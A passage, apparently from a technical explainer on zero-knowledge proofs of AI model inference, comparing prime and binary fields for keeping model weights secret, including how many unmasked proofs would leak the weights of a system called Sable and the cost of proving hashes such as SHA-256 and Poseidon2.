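- **A list of what stays public.** Besides the prompt and the reply, this could include the architecture, the length of hidden text, the proof's size and arrival time, and any failures.

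### Whether the field affects secrecy

Masks can hide the weights in both kinds of field, and repeated openings exhaust a fixed codeword in both. The choice of field affects how quickly an unmasked proof leaks and how much work some forms of protection take.

Packing several weights into each field element means that unmasked commitments reveal the weights after fewer proofs. Sable stores one 8-bit weight in each element, while a 128-bit binary field element can hold sixteen. If Sable packed sixteen weights into each element and kept the rest of its layout, each column would be a sixteenth as long, and about 1,200 proofs would reveal the weights instead of 19,000. Masking is therefore even more important for a developer who moves to a binary field for its compact commitments.

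On the other hand, binary fields could make it easier to hide the openings. FlashProve-Next has to prove hashes inside its zero-knowledge proof, so it uses the prime-field hash function Poseidon2. Its soundness therefore depends on an additional assumption about Poseidon2 that Song calls a heuristic. At this step, a binary-field system could prove hashes from an older standard function such as SHA-256 with much less work than a prime-field system would need. The same reduction in work would apply to wrapping a finished proof, as long as the verifier's work is mostly hashing.
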